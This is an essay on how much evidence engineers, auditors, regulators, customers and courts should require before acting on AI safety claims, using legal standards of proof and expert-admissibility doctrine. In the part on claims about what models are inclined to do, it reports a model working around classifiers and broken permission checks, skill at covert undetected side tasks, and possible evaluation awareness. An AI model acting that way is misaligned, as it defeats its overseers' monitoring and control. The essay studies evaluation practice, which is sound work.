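# Standards of Proof for AI Safety Claims: What Engineers, Auditors, Regulators, the Public and Courts Should Require

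## Safety claims, their audiences and the idea of a standard of proof

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence that a decision-maker needs before acting on a claim. The term comes from trials, where a criminal court needs more confidence to convict than a civil court needs to award damages. The same problem arises wherever people must act on inconclusive evidence, which now includes AI development. Companies that build AI models publish safety claims, which state that a system lacks a dangerous ability, has adequate safeguards, behaves as intended, or went through the checks the company had promised. Engineers, auditors, regulators, customers and sometimes juries must decide how to respond to these claims, but they have no common rule for how much evidence to require.

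### One test result and five readers

Suppose a developer sends a new model 520 prompts asking for harmful material, gets no harmful output, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The number is realistic, since AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public collections of such prompts, has 520. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a test of that size to work out how much a clean result (one in which the harmful event never occurs) can support.

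*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative claims that a model is safe enough or that its risks are under adequate control. When a developer reports "no harmful output in 520 prompts", the claim is descriptive, and anyone with the prompts, the model and the scoring rule could check it. The developer's further claim that the model is "safe to release" is normative and depends on who will use the model, for what purpose, and how much harm is tolerable.

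*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions for spotting claims that go beyond their tests: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weak evidence that the model reasons like a graduate scientist, though some developers have drawn that conclusion. Using results on 520 prompts to conclude that a model is "safe to release" also goes beyond what was tested.

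How much that step matters depends on the reader. An engineer deciding whether to ship would want to know whether the prompts resemble what users will type, and what other safeguards could keep a bad answer from causing harm. An auditor has to vouch for the statement to other people, and so needs records of which version of the model the developer tested, who scored the answers, and whether other tests went less well. A regulator needs to know whether the result bears on a legal duty, and whether the same test would be fair to the next developer. Customers are in a weaker position than any of these, because a hospital or bank that builds on the model usually sees neither the prompts nor the scoring and has to rely on the word "safe". A jury hears about the test after someone has been harmed, and must judge one event and one company's conduct, with an expert for the other side explaining what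 the 520 prompts left out.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and safety cases

Developers run evaluations, which are planned tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, which gives the model a fixed list of prompts, applies a scoring rule to its answers and counts the results. Other evaluations give the model long tasks with software tools, or measure how much better people perform with the model's help than without it.

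In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to make the system misbehave, changing their approach according to how it responds. A benchmark produces a rate, but a red team usually produces either a working attack or a report that capable people looked for one and failed.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. A clean result on 520 prompts would be one piece of evidence for one claim, and the developer would have to explain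 why it was relevant and whether it was enough. It might provide little support for a claim that the system meets the paper's sample objective, which is a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths.

### Four kinds of safety claim

What counts as good evidence depends on what the developer is claiming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published documents in 2026 that contain clear examples of four kinds of claim. Some of these documents are system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its tests. Others are risk reports, which come out every few months and cover all the company's models.

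Developers sometimes claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. As part of the evidence, experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight on a par with a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch, and said it held its conclusion "with some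 uncertainty".

The strength of a claim that a model is below a risk threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the company's August risk report, gives the old and new wording of the novel-weapons threshold. It used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new test. A statement in September that a model is below the threshold is therefore weaker than the same statement would have been in February.

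When a developer can no longer claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it can claim that a safeguard works. Buhl and colleagues anticipated this shift in 2024, and it has happened for known weapons, as opposed to novel ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and relies on protections such as classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones. For cybersecurity, the company wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, has nearly the same sentence. The value of such a statement depends on how hard and how skilfully the testers searched, which is also true of the 520 prompts.

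A third kind of claim concerns what a model is inclined to do, rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that its monitoring had found no overtly malicious acts, no long-term strategic deception and no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored, it did find the model working around classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

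Claims about behaviour have a particular weakness because the system under test may affect the evidence. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no concealment is weaker evidence of its absence when a model is better at concealing things. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, which is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

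Finally, a developer may claim that it followed a procedure it had promised. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to evaluating its models for catastrophic risks and publishing what it finds. Anthropic presented the February report as the first under the policy's third version. It also issued a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as a matter of compliance with the policy. Anthropic gave its own technical staff access to the redacted passages and promised access to some outside reviewers. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of that report. An outsider can check a procedural claim against the text of the promise, the dates and the records without understanding the model.

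A developer can keep its promise and still be wrong about safety, as the February report shows. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had published the report as promised, but the report did not account for those platforms. Buhl and colleagues argue more generally that a developer who shows that it followed its own safety policy must still explain why following the policy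 keeps the risk acceptable.

### Four questions about proof

Suppose a critic objects that the company ran the 520-prompt test itself, and the company replies that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. The reply doesn't answer the objection, because the critic is disputing how much weight the evidence deserves, while the company is disputing who has to supply evidence. Legal systems treat these as separate questions and distinguish two others.

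The side with the burden of proof must produce evidence and persuade, and it loses if the matter stays in doubt. In a safety case, the developer carries this burden because reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the person who sues carries it. If the evidence from the 520 prompts left everyone exactly undecided, a safety case reviewer would therefore refuse to approve the release, while a jury in a lawsuit against the developer would find for the developer.

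Developers often leave the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence for a claim must be, unstated. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained that readers could not tell what higher score would have changed the answer. Some authors do give numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a company named RobotCorp, in which the probability of harm without human malice must be below 1 in 20,000. The case divides that limit equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own ends.

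A figure like 1 in 20,000 is a limit on harm. A standard of proof sets how sure a reviewer must be that the true probability is below that limit. The running example has both parts. Kaur calculated that 520 prompts with no harmful output give 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful output on prompts of that sort is under about one in 174. A developer could call a system "safe" after showing with high confidence that it meets a lenient limit, or with little confidence that it meets a strict one.

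Admissibility is whether a decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all. A judge can exclude an expert's test as legally unreliable if the method is unsound or the expert applied it unsoundly, and the jury then never hears of it. Outside the courtroom there is seldom such a gatekeeper, and anyone who reads a press release learns of the 520 prompts, whatever their quality. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar rule for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors who could not show their test materials to reviewers, even in confidence, could still mention a safety result as context, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

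Evidence that passes the gate may still carry little weight. On Kaur's analysis, a clean test result is strong evidence about harms common enough that the test would probably have encountered them, but weak evidence about rare ones. Weight also depends on the source. METR (2026) judged, with stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR disclosed that it was not paid and that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. It based its observations on API access to the model and some information from the company. These conditions do not justify rejecting the judgment, but a reader may reasonably give it less weight than one from an evaluator with fuller access and sole control of the text. The same reader might give the September system card somewhat less weight still, since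 Anthropic ran most of those evaluations in-house.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who acts on an uncertain safety claim can make two errors: releasing an unsafe system or holding back a safe one. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that poor measurement leads to both false security about unsafe systems and needless restrictions on safe ones. With a given test, requiring stronger evidence makes the first error rarer but the second more common, so reducing both requires a better test.

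The harm done by holding back is harder to see, because it consists of things that people did not get to do, but the history of one model's safeguards shows some of it. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". Its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered on average in less than 5 percent of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The safeguards also allowed the company to offer Fable to all users, according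 to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer can thus withhold some answers in order to release the model as a whole, and can be too cautious or too lax in either decision.

Kaur expresses the balance between the two errors as a loss ratio, the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The higher the ratio, the more evidence a decision-maker should want. The ratio varies with the type of harm, since a usable weapon design is far worse than a rude answer. It also varies with who is deciding, because the same mistake affects different people differently.

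When a release is delayed, the development team immediately loses revenue and falls behind competitors, while much of the damage from a catastrophic misuse would fall on strangers. An auditor has most to fear from vouching for a system that later does harm, and gains little when a bold release goes well. Regulators are in a similar position because the public will blame them for a disaster, but researchers whose tools arrived a year late may never learn why. Customers face different risks depending on how they use the model. A biologist loses an afternoon when a classifier blocks a harmless question, whereas a firm that uses the model with patients could lose far more from one dangerous answer.

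A jury cannot undo the release of an AI system, but it can wrongly make a careful developer pay damages or wrongly deny an injured person compensation. In an ordinary dispute over money, there is no strong legal reason to consider either mistake worse.

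## How legal systems set the level of proof

American courts vary how much proof they require because some mistakes are worse than others. A police officer needs only a few facts to stop someone in the street, an ordinary claim for money requires more proof, and a criminal conviction requires the most.

| Standard of proof | Decisions it governs | What the decision-maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop by the police | Specific facts that point to a crime, more than a hunch |
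| Probable cause | An arrest, a search warrant, an indictment | A fair probability of a crime, or of finding evidence of one |
| Substantial evidence | A court's review of an agency's findings | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the finding |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil claims; a judge's decision to admit expert evidence | A belief that the claim is more likely true than false |
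| Clear and convincing evidence | Commitment to a mental hospital, ending parental rights, loss of citizenship | A firm belief that the claim is true |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | Near certainty, though not absolute certainty |

Substantial evidence is hard to place in this order, because a court applying it reviews someone else's finding and need not agree with it. Otherwise the order roughly follows how serious a decision is for the person affected and how hard it is to undo. A street stop may last minutes, and a person arrested on probable cause can still contest the charge at trial. By the same reasoning, a developer would need less evidence to let a few hundred people try a model than to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model), because nobody can recall them afterwards.

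Courts rarely attach numbers to standards of proof. Preponderance of the evidence is the exception, since "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5. For reasonable doubt, writers usually assume 0.9 or 0.95, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Legal Concept of Evidence*. Its entry *Legal Probabilism* suggests 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018) argue that judges should give jurors a percentage. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that formulas would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical. This objection is weaker for engineers and regulators, who already work with numbers.

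### Choosing a standard by the cost of error

In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but ruled against the boy because state law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. New York's highest court called the difference between the two standards "tenuous", though that difference had determined the outcome. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1970 (*In re Winship*), holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt when the state accuses an adult or a child of a crime.

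Justice Harlan agreed with the result and wrote separately to explain why standards of proof differ. Judges and juries can only form a belief about what probably happened. Lowering the standard in a criminal trial frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each error is. Harlan thought the two errors were about equally serious in a private suit for money, but that convicting an innocent person was far worse than acquitting a guilty one. Justice Black dissented, arguing that the Constitution never mentions reasonable doubt and that judges should not substitute their own ideas of fairness for its text.

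In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a man's mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. Texas's highest court had held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit him, while he argued for the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence. It rejected a preponderance because a wrongful commitment would injure him far more than a wrongful release would harm the state, so he should not have to share the risk of error equally.

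The justices also thought the harms from the two possible errors were less unequal than in a prosecution. Doctors and relatives keep observing a patient and can correct a mistaken commitment, while a sick person whom a court mistakenly releases goes without treatment. In addition, they doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis relies so heavily on interpretation.

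That last reason matters for claims about what an AI model is inclined to do. If no available method can show beyond a reasonable doubt that a model lacks hidden goals, a regulator who requires such proof has in effect banned the model. The ban may be justified, but the regulator should defend it as a ban. The argument about correction also works only if someone keeps watching after the decision and can reverse it.

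In *Rivera v. Minnich* (1987), a man whom a jury had found to be a child's father argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the mother should have had to prove paternity by clear and convincing evidence. The Court already required that standard before a state could end a parent's rights, and he wanted the same protection against acquiring a parent's duties. The majority disagreed. It reasoned that a state trying to end a family relationship has greater resources than the parent and is taking away something the parent already has. In a paternity suit, the mother and the alleged father have roughly equal interests, so the majority thought each should bear about the same risk of error. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that a paternity finding creates a lifelong relationship and an open-ended duty of financial support lasting at least 18 years, with jail as a possible penalty for not paying.

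The justices in *Rivera* therefore agreed that the consequences of error mattered but disagreed about how serious they were. Custom also influenced them. The majority wrote that a principal reason for requiring more than a preponderance in earlier cases had been that most states already did so. The consequences of error explain much of the variation in American standards of proof, but history and legal habit explain some of it.

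### Standards in England, Germany and France

English law has two standards of proof. In civil cases a claimant must prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, the English name for a preponderance, and in criminal cases the prosecution must make the jury sure of guilt. There is no general middle standard for serious civil allegations. In *Re B* (2008), a case about alleged child abuse, the House of Lords confirmed that the civil standard does not rise with the gravity of an allegation or of its consequences.

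Courts in continental Europe base the standard of proof on the judge's state of mind. Under section 286 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a court decides according to its free conviction whether a factual assertion is true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has described the necessary certainty as one that silences doubt without excluding it completely. Under France's Code of Criminal Procedure, judges and jurors in the most serious trials need only decide whether they have an *intime conviction*, or inner conviction, of guilt.

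On a strict reading of the two standards, a claimant with a 70 percent chance of being right would win a civil case in New York and lose it in Munich. It is hard to know how often this happens. Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that civil-law countries do not clearly separate their criminal and civil standards, and that nobody has established how a standard based on subjective belief compares with the American ones. A German judge who claims to be convinced may in practice be deciding on something closer to a probability.

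### Turning costs into a threshold

Harlan cited a 1968 article by the law professor John Kaplan, who put the reasoning about errors into mathematical form. Suppose a decision-maker can either act or refuse to act, and let p be the probability that the facts justify acting. The expected cost of refusing is p multiplied by the cost of wrongly refusing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) multiplied by the cost of wrongly acting. Acting is the better choice when refusing has the higher expected cost, which happens when:

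p > 1 / (1 + cost of wrongly refusing / cost of wrongly acting)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The threshold for conviction would then be 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91.

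For an AI developer, acting means releasing the model, which is justified if the model is safe. With a loss ratio of 100, releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. The developer should then release only if the probability that the model is safe exceeds 1/(1 + 1/100), or about 0.99, so the probability that it is unsafe must be below about 1 percent. That limit would be about 9 percent with a loss ratio of 10, and about 0.01 percent with a loss ratio of 10,000.

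This 1 percent applies to the probability that the model is unsafe, not to its rate of harmful output. The clean result on 520 prompts is not enough to determine that probability, which also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test. Courts have a similar difficulty in choosing a starting probability. A juror who starts with some probability of guilt seems to violate the presumption of innocence, but one who starts at zero could never convict, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

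A threshold also gives little information about how many mistakes of each kind will occur. If jurors convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9, and their probabilities are accurate, they should expect at most one conviction in ten to be wrong. But the number of guilty people who go free depends on how strong the evidence is across the cases that reach trial. Similarly, a 1 percent limit on the probability that a released model is unsafe should keep unsafe models to at most one in a hundred of those released, but it does not determine how many safe models developers hold back.

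### Should the threshold vary from case to case?

The simple formula counts only the losses from mistakes. Lillquist, a legal scholar, pointed out in 2002 that correct decisions have value too. Measuring each loss as the difference in value between the right outcome and the wrong one accounts for this. For example, the loss from holding back a safe medical model would include the benefit patients would have gained from its release.

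If the threshold depends on the harm done by wrong verdicts, however, it should vary with that harm. Wrongly convicting someone of murder does more damage than wrongly convicting them of shoplifting, so a murder charge might require stronger proof. The law officially applies one standard to all criminal charges, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether jurors do. An argument based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work supports the single standard. Dworkin held that accused people have a right to have the moral harm of wrongful conviction weighed consistently, and a standard that varied by charge would expose some of them to a greater risk of that harm than others. The legal scholar Picinali objects to varying the standard because the severity of a punishment is no reason to believe or disbelieve that someone committed the crime.

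Neither objection is decisive for AI releases. A release decision does not condemn anyone, so nobody is wronged if a model that could help build weapons faces a stricter threshold than one that recommends films. Picinali's point does support having one group set the loss ratio and another estimate the probability that the model is unsafe. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch could lower its risk estimate when its real concern is that delay is expensive.

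### When bare statistics pass the threshold

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a well-known challenge to numerical thresholds in 1977. Suppose that 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers sue a spectator picked at random. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, which satisfies the preponderance standard, yet few people think the organisers should win. The same evidence would let them win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

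In Tribe's example, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses. There are no other witnesses. The ownership figure makes it 80 percent likely that the company is responsible, but most lawyers would call the evidence insufficient. The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case that the injured woman lost.

Some defenders of numerical thresholds reply that the intuition is a prejudice. Jurors readily believe eyewitnesses, who are often wrong, and relying more on statistics might make verdicts more accurate. Courts have also accepted statistics when they had little else. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court used market shares to assign liability among the makers of a harmful drug, because nobody could tell which company had sold the doses in question. In 2008 a Missouri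 appeals court wrote that a DNA match can be enough to convict if the sample's location, quantity and type rule out casual contact and the odds against another source are high enough.

Most writers accept the intuition and try to explain it. One explanation is that thin evidence is suspicious, because a plaintiff who offers only ownership figures may have failed to look for a timetable or a driver's log, or may have found one that pointed to the other company. This explains the bus case fairly well, but in the rodeo example no better evidence exists. Another is that a verdict for the plaintiff would create bad incentives, because spectators would have no legal reason to pay if the organisers could win against those who did.

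A third explanation depends on whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. Blue Bus would own 80 percent of the buses whichever company's bus had hit the woman. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng 2013) makes a related argument in terms of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, such a statistic is available against a defendant regardless of what the defendant did, so its likelihood ratio is one and it has no value as evidence. Dahlman disputes the calculation and argues that, on plausible assumptions, the ratio is well above one.

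Even if the calculation remains in dispute, it is useful to ask whether a developer's statistic would be different if the model were unsafe. "Most released models have caused no serious harm" resembles the share of blue buses, because the figure would be the same whether or not the new model was dangerous. The 520-prompt test is better evidence, at least about common harms, because an unsafe model would probably have produced a different result.

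### When a claim has several parts

In a lawsuit over a car accident, a plaintiff may have to prove both that the defendant was speeding and that the crash caused a neck injury. Suppose each element has a probability of 0.6 and the two are independent. Each passes the preponderance test, so on the usual understanding the plaintiff wins. But the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the plaintiff's case as a whole is probably false.

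A court could require the whole case to pass the threshold, but the standard for each element would then depend on how many elements the law lists. Allen and Leiter, two critics of probabilistic theories, compared murder, which in a simplified definition has two elements, with theft, which has four. If the overall threshold were 0.9 and the elements were independent and equally well supported, the prosecution would have to prove each element of murder to about 0.95 and each element of theft to about 0.97. Requiring more proof of each element for the lesser crime seems arbitrary.

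Cheng proposes comparing the plaintiff's story with the defendant's instead of with a fixed number. In a trial, each side tells a story about what happened, and jurors ask which story the evidence better supports. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the plaintiff should win when the probability of the plaintiff's story divided by the probability of the defendant's is greater than one. In the accident case, the defendant's story might be that there was no speeding and the neck injury was old. That story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the plaintiff's has a probability of 0.36, so the plaintiff wins. The plaintiff's story also beats each mixed version, in which only one element is true, because each of those has a probability of 0.24.

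On this account, the familiar 0.5 threshold is correct only when the defendant's story is that the plaintiff's is false. Critics respond that defendants are entitled to deny the plaintiff's story without offering their own. Cheng answers that jurors will construct the best story they can for a defendant who offers none. Urbaniak, a philosopher, points out that the result depends on splitting the defendant's position into separate stories, since their combined probability is 0.64. Allen and Stein add that simply comparing the stories ignores how much stronger one is than the other.

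Urbaniak's objection is especially serious for AI safety. Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of being safe, and could be unsafe in three different ways, each with a probability of 0.2. "Safe" is the most probable single story, but the model is more likely to be unsafe than safe. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs the total probability of failure, so Cheng's comparison is a poor rule for that decision even if it correctly describes civil trials.

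Probabilities also multiply in safety cases, whose conclusions often depend on several claims all being true. If a case relies on ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.90. A reviewer who checked each claim separately against a 99 percent threshold could approve a case with about a one in ten chance that at least one claim is false. How much that matters depends on whether the system has other protections when a claim fails.

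### Effects on future conduct

Harlan compared the harms that wrong verdicts do to the people in the case. Kaplow argues that a standard of proof should also reflect how verdicts change everyone else's behaviour. The prospect of liability deters people from causing harm, but the risk of mistaken liability discourages them from doing useful things. Doctors may avoid high-risk patients, for example, and companies may avoid competing aggressively. The best threshold depends on the size of these effects, which have little to do with whether a particular claim is more likely true than false.

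Kaplow also criticises the common argument that criminal cases need stronger proof because the stakes are high. High stakes make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions worse. In Kaplan's formula, multiplying the harm from each mistake by the same number does not change the threshold. To set a threshold, a developer therefore needs to know how much worse one mistake is than the other, not just that AI is important.

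Kaplow shows how odd legal reasoning about proof would look elsewhere by imagining doctors applying it to surgery. They would operate whenever a disease was more than 50 percent likely, on the ground that society had no particular stake in the result. Real doctors compare how much the operation would help a sick patient with how much it would harm a healthy one. Kaplow considers this a close analogy for legal rules that regulate future conduct, and a looser one for liability rules, which influence people before they act. Deciding whether to release a model is like deciding whether to operate, so Kaplan's formula arguably suits release decisions better than the trials for which he devised it.

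The standard of proof for release decisions still affects developers' incentives. Developers would have a reason to choose easy tests if regulators accepted every clean result, however easy the test, and a reason to stop looking for failures if regulators treated every disclosed failure as grounds for refusal. A sensible threshold would need to allow for both reactions, which are hard to estimate in advance.

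Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reply to both Kaplow and Cheng. They argue that judges and jurors should compare how plausible the competing accounts are, without assigning probabilities. In their view, this method matches ordinary reasoning, avoids the paradoxes and works alongside the legal rules that already guide people's conduct. In the version Allen developed with Pardo, a prosecutor must offer a plausible account of guilt and leave no plausible account of innocence.

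The method has its own weaknesses. Its supporters have not said very precisely what makes an account plausible, the best available account may still be bad, and a persuasive story can conceal prejudice. Still, the criminal version suggests that a safety reviewer could usefully list every plausible way the model could be unsafe despite the evidence. For the 520 prompts, the list would include the possibility that the developer took them from a public collection and the model had learned to refuse those particular requests.

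### When evidence is missing or one side holds it

The burden of proof includes two duties, which can fall on different sides. A party with the burden of production must offer enough evidence to make the issue worth deciding, or it loses without a full hearing. This burden can shift between sides during a case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if doubt remains, and it normally stays with the same side throughout.

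These rules determine who loses when evidence is missing, but they don't measure how much is missing. Nance, a legal scholar, argues that a court should not find a defendant liable unless the evidence is reasonably complete, meaning it includes what a conscientious investigation would have produced. Other writers would keep a numerical threshold and lower the probability when the evidence is one-sided. Either approach would affect a developer that ran several tests and reported only the clean one. The reported test would still contain 520 prompts, but a reviewer who learned of the other tests could reasonably refuse to decide until the developer produced them.

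In U.S. civil cases, controlling the evidence does not by itself subject a party to a higher standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company had to prove that they fell within an exemption. The workers argued for clear and convincing evidence, partly because employers hold many of the relevant records. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, noting that employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where a preponderance is enough. It recognised higher civil standards only where a statute or the Constitution requires them, or in rare cases such as those in which the government takes unusual coercive action against an individual.

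American courts have other ways to deal with one-sided evidence. They can order a party to hand over documents, and can let a jury infer that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt its case. They also use presumptions, which direct a court to assume one fact once a party has proved another. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case ordinarily requires the other side to produce evidence against the assumed fact but leaves the burden of persuasion unchanged. Some statutes presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

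Suppose the developer has lost the transcripts of its 520 tests. A safety case reviewer can withhold approval whatever the reason for the loss. In a federal lawsuit, if the developer had a duty to preserve the transcripts and nothing could replace them, the judge could tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the developer, but only after finding that the developer had meant to deprive the other side of them.

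## How courts decide whether technical evidence is reliable enough to hear

Suppose someone sues the developer, and the developer calls an engineer to tell the jury about the 520 prompts. An American judge first decides whether that testimony is admissible. Lawyers call this screening gatekeeping, and it is meant to keep jurors from relying on an opinion that sounds expert but has no good basis.

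### From general acceptance to Daubert

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the appeals court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before courts admit evidence based on it, and that the lie-detector test had not.

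The Frye test spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but the result depends on whom they include in the relevant field. Bite-mark comparison, for example, is generally accepted if the field includes only people who do it for a living. The test also excludes good new methods until specialists generally accept them.

New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and several other states still use versions of Frye, and judges have begun applying it to AI output. In the New York case *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember what he had typed. The judge ran the same calculation in Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington State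 judge excluded a phone video that a murder defendant's expert had sharpened with AI, because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique.

Federal courts abandoned Frye in 1993. The families of two children born with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced Frye and that judges must examine an expert's method themselves. It suggested that they consider:

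- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other specialists have reviewed it, for example before publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". The majority thought judges could assess reliability, and added that cross-examination and contrary evidence remain the normal ways to challenge evidence that is shaky but admissible.

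The families lost again under Daubert, even though it looked more generous than Frye. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to the fact that none of the experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limb defects before the families hired them. The families also had to show that the drug more likely than not caused the defects, which the judges took to mean that it must more than double the risk. If 10 in 10,000 babies ordinarily have a defect and 15 in 10,000 exposed babies have it, the drug accounts for only five of those 15 cases, so it probably did not cause any particular one.

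Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the transformer fluid he worked with. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs developed a different kind of tumour. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions. It held that appeals courts should defer to trial judges on such rulings, and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion". A sound study may still not support the opinion an expert draws from it. A court could raise the same objection to an expert who concludes from the 520 prompts that a model is "safe to release".

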